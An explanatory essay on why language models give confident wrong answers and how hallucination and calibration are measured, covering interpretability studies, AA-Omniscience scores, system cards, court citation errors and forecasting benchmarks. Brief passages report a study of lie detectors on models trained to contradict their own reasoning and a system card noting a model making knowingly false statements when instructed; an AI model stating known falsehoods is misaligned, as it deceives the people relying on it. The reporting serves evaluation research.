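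In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a related mechanism for Claude models, in which refusal is the default and features for known entities suppress it. A confident error can occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact. Adam Kalai's birthday would fit this pattern if DeepSeek-V3 works the same way, because his name appears on many papers that do not mention his date of birth. Ferrando's results support an effect of unfamiliarity more clearly than a default of refusal. Gemma answered many questions about unknown entities without steering, and strengthening the known-entity direction made only a small difference.

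### Why a model may answer anyway

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions even when their activations indicate that no answer is available. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed a document that the test's designers had removed.

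Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues subtract the highest score for a token that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the highest score for any other token:

Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain)

A positive Δ favours answering, and its sign matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

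Every attention head and every processing layer between them adds its output to the activations, so Δ is approximately the sum of their contributions. To find the components that matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one. They tuned the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once while pushing all gates open and once while pushing them shut. They labelled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed shut despite the pressure to open. In the median model, these two groups made up 5.2% of all components. The commitment-promoting ones were more concentrated in earlier layers, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards abstaining often comes too late and is too weak to reverse the decision.

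They tested this by multiplying the output of each group. The table gives the average error rates across the ten models for multipliers of up to three.

| Components amplified | False answers | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Amplifying the components that promote abstention removed about a third of the false answers, but false abstentions rose by almost as many percentage points as false answers fell. The two rates add up to about 62% in every row. The intervention therefore made the models more cautious without making them better at recognising which questions they could answer.

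At multipliers of ten and above, the two groups behaved differently. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components brought false abstentions close to zero. Amplifying the abstention-promoting ones did not eliminate false answers, whose rate levelled off well above zero and was nearly the same at a multiplier of 1,000 as at 100. The plateau follows from normalisation, a step in which the model rescales its activations to a standard size. If R stands for everything else the model has computed, h for the amplified output and α for the multiplier, then for large α

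(R + αh) / size(R + αh) ≈ h / size(h)

Both α and R drop out, so a larger multiplier has no further effect. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention-promoting components cannot guarantee abstention on their own. But R includes most of what the model has computed about the question, so these extreme settings show what the components do in isolation, in a state that ordinary use would not produce. A false-abstention rate near zero is also not an achievement in itself, since a model that answered every question would have a rate of zero.

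When the researchers removed the "commitment-promoting" components, the models answered more often, the opposite of what the label suggests. In 31.7% of cases they switched from abstaining to answering, and in 3.4% they switched the other way. The AUROC of Δ fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of other components at random. The "commitment-promoting" components must therefore carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, and it is too simple to describe the process as an early push to answer followed by a late correction.

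### Certainty despite the right answer

Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) did, in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected trivia and search questions that a model consistently got right over six attempts, then looked for errors when the same questions were asked in a different setting. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob, who is less clever than his friend Alice, takes a test where half marks are enough to pass.

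Some answers were now wrong, and the researchers measured the model's certainty in them in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Instruction tuning made the models more certain of their errors. With the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors were above 0.9. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was no less certain of its errors than one with 9 billion.

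These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. When the researchers measured certainty by token probability, 18% to 36% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either prompt did so under both, compared with an overlap of 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low would let such errors through, and all three that Simhi and colleagues tried left a substantial share in place.

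The Bob prompt is weaker evidence than the child prompt. It describes a mediocre student and recommends guessing, so a wrong answer may be a good prediction of what Bob would write. A high token probability would then reflect confidence that Bob would write the answer, not that the answer is correct. The child prompt gives no comparable reason for a mistake. Its results suggest that a small change of setting can produce a consistent error, so such an error need not be a misconception copied from the training data. Resampling the prompt cannot reveal an error produced this way, but asking the plain question could, since the model answers that correctly.

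### Probes outside their training data

A probe might still detect an error when the output looks certain, provided that it tracks truth and not something that accompanied truth in its training examples. If all the false statements in the training set are as odd as "Paris is the capital of Japan", a probe can score well by detecting oddness, and it will then classify a popular misconception as true.

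In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and a method by Burns and colleagues on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They also argue on conceptual grounds that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above chance, but the raw token scores did about as well in most cases without any training, so the result is weak evidence for a general truth signal. The scoring was also generous because it counted a reversed signal as success. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which tends to rank wrong answers above right ones, received 0.7. The probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.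 Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one.

More capable models have not solved the problem of detectors failing on unfamiliar cases. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors: two kinds of probe, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. Across 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters, all four improved with model capability when prompts told the models to lie. Cooney then applied them to 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. The probes and the classifier became much less accurate. Only the judge still performed well, averaging 82% accuracy over lies and honest statements, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Lies differ from hallucinations,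 but detectors for both have to work on cases unlike those they learned from.

### What "the model knows" can mean

Saying that a model knows it is wrong can mean that a signal of the error can be decoded from the model, that the model uses the signal, or that the model can report it. Each meaning requires different evidence, and a model may meet one condition without the others.

**Decodable** means that a classifier can read the signal from the activations. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the contributions of their circuit's components. In 81.4% of cases it decided correctly whether to answer, compared with 69.2% for the model's own Δ, and it reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Unlike amplification, this improved the separation between the two kinds of question. Even a simple weighted sum of the same contributions achieved most of the gain, so the information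 was fairly easy to read, although the model's own first-token scores did not fully reflect it. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only about 0.53 on this task, probably because a model can give the same unsupported answer every time.

A probe that predicts a model's errors may also have learned only which questions are hard for any system, such as those about obscure people. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model's P(IK) predicted its own model's successes only slightly better than it predicted the other model's, so some of the signal is specific to the model.

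A signal is **used** if changing it changes the model's behaviour. The unknown-entity direction in Gemma meets this condition, because adding it produced refusals and removing it prevented them. Most truth probes have not met it. For example, the probe that chose the best of 30 answers acted on the model's output from outside.

A signal is **reportable** if the model's own words reflect it. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. Gemma favoured "yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the entity directions changed the answer only slightly, although the same kind of intervention had made the chat model refuse almost every question. A model can therefore wrongly say it knows something even when its activations mark the name as unfamiliar.

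A model can't tell that it is wrong in any of these senses if the error leaves no internal trace. If it has learned a misconception from its training text and has no competing answer, its activations may look the same as they do for a fact.

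## How often do released models answer falsely instead of declining?

Published hallucination rates for language models range from below 1% to above 90%. Some of the spread comes from real differences between models and between questions, but much of it comes from researchers using different denominators. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered falsely on 26% of all questions, which is 54% of the questions it answered and 33% of the questions it did not answer correctly. For o4-mini, which hardly ever declined, the same three rates were 75%, 76% and 99%.

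Someone deciding whether to believe a model's answer needs to know what share of the answers it gives are wrong. How often the model declines when it cannot answer correctly is a separate measure, which counts only the questions it could not answer correctly.

Errors in longer answers can be counted per claim or per response. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking: 0.8% of its claims were false, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error, down from 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The rate therefore fell by 47% per claim and 34% per response. If errors occurred independently, the two GPT-5.2 figures would be consistent with about seven claims per response. OpenAI designed the prompts to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the rates are far lower than on tests of hard questions.

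### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built a test that penalizes models for answering wrongly but not for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for existing models. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the county that contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The model being tested cannot search the web and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

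Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question is about the energy content of coal coke, and the expected answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" counts as partly right and "28.0" as wrong. An admission of ignorance followed by two possible answers counts as not attempted, so the test mostly counts errors stated confidently. But the grading instructions also count some near misses as wrong, such as "1.5" for a software version whose full number is 1.5.0.

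With c right answers, p partly right, i wrong and a not attempted, the two main measures are

Net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. Any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate determine the third. The figures in italics below are calculated this way from published ones, and all are rounded.

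| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | *22%* | *62%* | *−6* | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | *31%* | *33%* | 4.8 | 48% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | *49%* | *12%* | *−10* | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (2026) | 68% | *22%* | *10%* | 46 | *69%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (2026) | *59%* | *5%* | *37%* | 54 | 11% |

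Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave false answers to about 22% of the questions, yet their hallucination rates are 26% and 69%. The rate divides a model's false answers by all the questions it failed to get right, which were 84% of the total for Haiku and only 32% for Fable. For a user who has just received an answer, Fable is much safer than Haiku. Leaving aside partly right answers, 24% of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's and 7% of Carbon's. The two Claude models took different versions of the test, so the comparison between them is only approximate.

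A model's hallucination rate can rise because it has learned something. Suppose it gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 20%, because it answered 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%.

### A year of scores

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, the score for declining every question. By 5 September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43 on the same version of the test.

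Most of that progress came from knowing more, at least in Anthropic's models. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 67% right on this version, and its net score implies that it got about 24% wrong. The share of right answers rose by 31 percentage points, while the share of wrong ones fell by only about 7. Among the questions that each model could not answer correctly, the share answered falsely rose from 48% to about 73%. Those questions were probably harder for Fable 5.1, but both models had the same instruction to admit ignorance.

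The selection of questions may also exaggerate the progress. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models available in 2025 and used the results to keep the set difficult. This put those models at a disadvantage that does not apply to later models in the same way.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average than on the original, although Fable 5.1 scored 3 points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 1 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. The rise from 4.8 to 54 is too large for the new questions to explain, but a difference of two or three points between versions means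 little.

That ranking is also out of date. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a newer Anthropic model, released in November, at the top of Artificial Analysis' overall capabilities index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, as the blogger thezvi describes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### How much an error should cost

The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest half a point as an alternative. With that penalty, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and Carbon about 56, so Carbon would lose its lead. Carbon scores higher when the penalty exceeds roughly 0.54 points. With a penalty of 9 points, which corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, Carbon would still score above zero while Fable would score −130. The better model therefore depends on the use. For brainstorming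 names that the user will look up anyway, Fable's extra right answers may matter more than its extra wrong ones.

The hallucination rate has no such trade-off, because a model can bring it to zero by never answering. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the September list, at 1%. A model that small can store few facts about Arkansas farms or software versions, so it most likely declined nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the November list, at 4%. Its net score was no higher than Fable's 46, so it must have got at most about 48% of the questions right, compared with Carbon's 59%.

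Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its overall Intelligence Index, which can fail to reward a model for learning more because it includes the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to one question in every hundred, all of them questions it now declines. Higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but the hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71% and subtract 0.11, so Fable would gain nothing on the index despite making no new errors. The same change would add a full point to its net score.

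Secondhand accounts often omit that the hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model failed to get right, not of all questions. In *Bigger models are not the way*, arrowtsx (2026) quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for the open model GLM-5.2, and infers that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much. That would follow only if both models failed to get the same number of questions right. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) cites AA-Omniscience data and writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. If 22% was the test's hallucination rate, Grok 4.2 hallucinated on a smaller share of all questions.

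Voss's headline figure for Carbon is also doubtful. On 1 November, Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 11% and Argon 4%. Voss cites an update of 7 November, so the figure may have changed, but a mix-up between the two Gemini models seems more likely. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it had the highest net score.

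AA-Omniscience is strong evidence about how models handle obscure facts without reference material, and weaker evidence about ordinary use. All its questions are in English, many of its sources come from English-speaking countries, and GPT-5's role in writing the questions may favour related models. Results also vary by subject. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model on law and software, GPT-5.1 on business, and Grok 4 on health and science.

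### What developers report

Developers also publish hallucination results in system cards, the testing and safety documents that accompany new models. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it can't look anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos releases are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The card's result therefore fits Fable 5.1's high accuracy and high hallucination rate on the independent test.

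OpenAI had seen the same pattern earlier. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* says that the reasoning model o3 hallucinated 33% of the time in one test, twice as often as the older o1. The newer model made more claims, so it produced more accurate claims and more false ones. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why. In both cases, a more capable model answered more readily, and the errors in its extra answers cancelled or outweighed the gain on a measure that counts errors.

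Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview shows that a model can have broad knowledge and still decline to answer when unsure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic measured the model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 70.8%. Anthropic also tested it in 12 languages with questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these questions wrongly, the lowest share of the models compared, because it tended to say it was unsure.

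A system card may also report false statements that the model knew were false. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to make such statements when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low. To the user, these statements look just like hallucinations, but teaching the model more facts or better judgement of its own uncertainty would not prevent them.

Figures from different system cards can rarely be used to track change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its safety scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because the company changes its datasets, graders and policies. It also says that error rates on deliberately difficult prompts do not represent ordinary use. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected its results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

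Outsiders often can't check such results. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who say that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, and who mention its internal hallucination benchmark in making this criticism. OpenAI's announcement also reported Astra's highest scores across effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. Choosing the best of several results favours lucky runs, and the scores shown may come from different settings. The independent figures suggest that effort makes little difference to factual recall, since Astra scored 44 on AA-Omniscience at one effort setting and 43 at a higher one.

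### Summaries, searches and citations

Models make fewer false statements when they are given the information they need. In a summarisation test, the model receives a document, and any statement the document does not support is an error. Voss cites July 2026 results from the AI company Vectara's leaderboard, where the hallucination rate for simple summaries was 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

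These rates measure a different ability from recall. Jackson and colleagues cite a September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example of a model that knows a lot but often answers falsely when it doesn't know the answer. The same family of models can therefore look reliable when summarizing a text and unreliable when answering questions about obscure facts. A model summarizing a text has little reason to fill gaps from memory, whereas a question about an obscure fact may supply none of the information needed to answer it.

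Longer work with documents is harder to grade. Artificial Analysis runs a test of 120 legal tasks from the company Harvey and checks each piece of work against the documents supplied for the task. A memo that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The penalty is severe, but a lawyer who relied on the memo might well consider it fair.

Web search can supply a fact that the model never learned, such as a computer scientist's birthday, but the model still needs to recognise that it lacks the fact. Jackson and colleagues argue that a poorly calibrated model may search unnecessarily and fail to search when it should. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software). A model that doesn't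 recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and answer from irrelevant pages.

An answer that cites a source can also be false, because the source may not exist or may not support the claim. Voss describes research by First Page Sage, a marketing agency, which found that AI platforms that declined more often also hallucinated less. On the three lowest-ranked platforms, citation errors were more common than hallucinations overall. In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, and treated the statements as Google's own.

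### Court filings and invented references

The most visible confident errors are invented cases cited in court filings. According to Voss, by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations.

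The eightfold increase doesn't show whether models became more likely to invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with a language model. If that number had grown sixteenfold while the share with an invented citation halved, the tracker's count would still have risen eightfold. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become more alert, which would raise the count without any change in the filings. The tracker counts court cases, so the case with 23 fabrications adds the same amount to the total as a case with one.

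The count also depends on whether people check the output. A lawyer who looks up every citation removes the false ones before the court sees them, so the tracker records failures of checking as well as failures of models. Both kinds of failure also occurred in a government-commissioned review by Deloitte Australia, which gave a partial refund in October 2025 after readers found invented academic references and a made-up quotation.

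The number of invented academic references can rise even while new models invent them less often. UA.News' *Nowe modele AI niemal przestały wymyślać odwołania akademickie*, relaying a report in Nature, describes an analysis of 50 widely cited quirks of language models. The researchers tested 20 models released since mid-2024 with the prompts that first revealed each quirk. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after publication, and the newest models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer-reviewed. Reusing well-known prompts may also make new models look better than they are, since developers could have trained them on those examples.

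In the same report, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, warns that the number of invented references in scientific papers has risen since 2023. He thinks this is probably because more authors use language models, including older ones.

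## How is the confidence of deployed systems checked?

People discovered the invented references in court filings and scientific papers by looking them up. Most answers from a deployed system are never checked this way, so its calibration is harder to measure in use than on a benchmark. Benchmark questions come with known answers, but in use the right answer may never be established, or may become known only months later, as when someone asks whether a treatment will work. Measurement is also harder because the questions change as users, laws and products change, and because a long reply may mix true and false claims.

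Token probabilities can indicate a model's confidence, but reading them requires access to the model's internals. Companies that sell models over the internet often withhold that access, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Testers therefore usually ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any chatbot.

### Humanity's Last Exam

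The most widely published figures for stated confidence come from a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and a second model compares the answer with the key. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard then reports accuracy alongside a root-mean-square calibration error:

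RMS calibration error = √(Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (accₖ − confₖ)²)

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is like ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The example system with 90% and 60% confidence, whose ECE was 12%, has an RMS error of 15.5%.

When the test came out in early 2025, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, with calibration errors above 80%. By November 2026, the most accurate entry on the leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. Much of the drop in calibration error follows from higher accuracy alone. A model that claims 100% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 100% minus its accuracy, so its error falls as its accuracy rises. The last column of the table gives 100% minus accuracy for comparison.

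| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| Second most accurate, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Most accurate, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

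Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did little better than a model that was always certain. The second most accurate entry had almost the same accuracy as Gemini but a calibration error of 20%, so hard questions do not make high calibration error unavoidable. The most accurate entry was much closer to constant certainty.

As with AA-Omniscience, the selection of questions disadvantaged the earliest models. Contributors could generally submit a question only if several leading models got it wrong, so any confident answer those models gave was likely to be an error. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured error, because they cause confident right answers to be marked wrong. Scale Labs removed some faulty questions in April 2025, and the Center for AI Safety, which created the test with Scale, continues to correct a version it maintains.

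### Hard questions and easy ones

A test of easier questions can give the opposite impression. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier, after publicly committing to an analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, but most were underconfident on the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions.

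Psychologists have long known of this hard-easy effect in people, and it may need no psychological explanation. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones. We therefore can't assume that a system will be as overconfident on a harder or easier test, or on a mixture of users' questions, as it was on the original test.

To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues prompted each model to predict a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. Each model also gave the probability that its prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared this with the actual probability, calculated from American life tables. With a one-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%.

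The researchers then measured how fast overconfidence grew as the best achievable probability fell. A model that always makes the best prediction but states the same confidence regardless of the margin would have a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence barely responded to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. However, this task makes difficulty unusually visible, since one year is obviously a narrower target than twenty, while a question about an obscure person's birthday contains no such clue.

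ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score to compare 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, which is what a system would get by choosing at random among the four options and stating 25% each time (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²). One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

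Some of the questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, were impossible to answer without having been there. The stronger models were cautious on these and usually stated 25% confidence, which was too low because they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. Flash-Lite's stated confidence clustered either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was most overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from well-known books.

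The paper calls Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored 0.143, much worse than its actual 0.103. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, so its low score came partly from separating right answers from wrong ones. The result is stronger evidence that its stated confidence can help people choose which answers to check than that the percentages can be taken literally.

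### What a stated percentage reflects

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a figure close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) attributes such results to learning from text, which teaches a model how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they express it.

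That explanation fits the small models well, but it can't be complete. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' activations, along a direction almost perpendicular to the one associated with stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, so the stated number seems largely disconnected from the internal estimate. When the researchers read that estimate and steered the stated confidence to match it, calibration error fell substantially. The RLCR experiments described earlier achieved a similar result through training.

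### Forecasts of real events

Questions about the future are useful for testing confidence because no model can have memorised the answers, and most of the answers eventually become known. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probabilities from AI systems and compares them with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

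In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the human lead at 0.017 and estimated that models were improving by about that much a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later.

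Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but do not demonstrate it.

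The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges another weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they and the newest systems have answered different questions, and comparing their scores requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the questions had resolved by spring 2026, mostly those with short horizons. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. A system could be well calibrated on questions about next week and badly calibrated on questions about next year, which take longer to score. Even the main leaderboard doesn't list a system until 50 days after it enters.

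Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported a Brier Index instead of the raw score. Epoch AI explains that an uninformed guess gets 50% on this scale and perfect foresight gets 100%. The change does not affect the rankings.

A separate tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the outdated human baseline, because its professionals and bots forecast in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. The gap depends heavily on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

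These results concern systems built for forecasting. Cassi's entry breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. A chatbot takes none of these steps when it adds a percentage to an ordinary answer.

### Agents and decisions

An agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, also needs to predict whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to make this prediction before and during tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most predicted their successes better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent to stop and ask for help, because the need for help often appears only after the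 work has begun.

Predictions of success are at least easy to grade where a program can check the finished work. The same is true of simple decisions, such as which team should handle a customer's complaint. Artificial Analysis compares systems on such decisions in its Decision Index, version 2.1. Many of the entries are decision models, which choose from a fixed list and give a probability for every option, so there is no need to ask for a percentage in words. With c for the probability of the chosen option and Z for the outcome (1 or 0), each question scores

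50 × (1 + Z − (c − Z)²)

The part after the first 1 is the RLCR reward, used here to grade models instead of training them. A right answer earns 50 to 100 points and a wrong one earns 0 to 50, with wrong answers earning less the more confident the model was.

The index therefore combines calibration with accuracy, and an overconfident model can outscore a perfectly calibrated one. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 100% averages 80 points. A model that is right 75% of the time and always gives a probability of 75% is perfectly calibrated but averages 78. A buyer who needs trustworthy probabilities should check calibration separately from the index.

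The index also gives a 15% weight to a test of whether a decision stays the same after changes that shouldn't affect it, such as moving or rewording the options. A question scores zero if the preferred option changes, and loses points if that option's probability shifts. The test needs only the model's own answers, not outcome data, so it suits a system whose errors take months to emerge. Like semantic entropy, it misses errors the model makes consistently.

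### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is an alternative to correcting a model's probabilities. It uses them to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, and it works for any model, even a poorly calibrated one.

Suppose a support desk wants software to sort messages into billing, technical and account queries, and accepts an error rate of 10%.

1. Collect 999 past messages for which staff have recorded the correct category. The model must not have trained on them.
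2. For each message, calculate a score that is high when the model finds the correct category improbable. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability it gave that category.
3. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. The position comes from (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 900. When the result is not a whole number, round it up.
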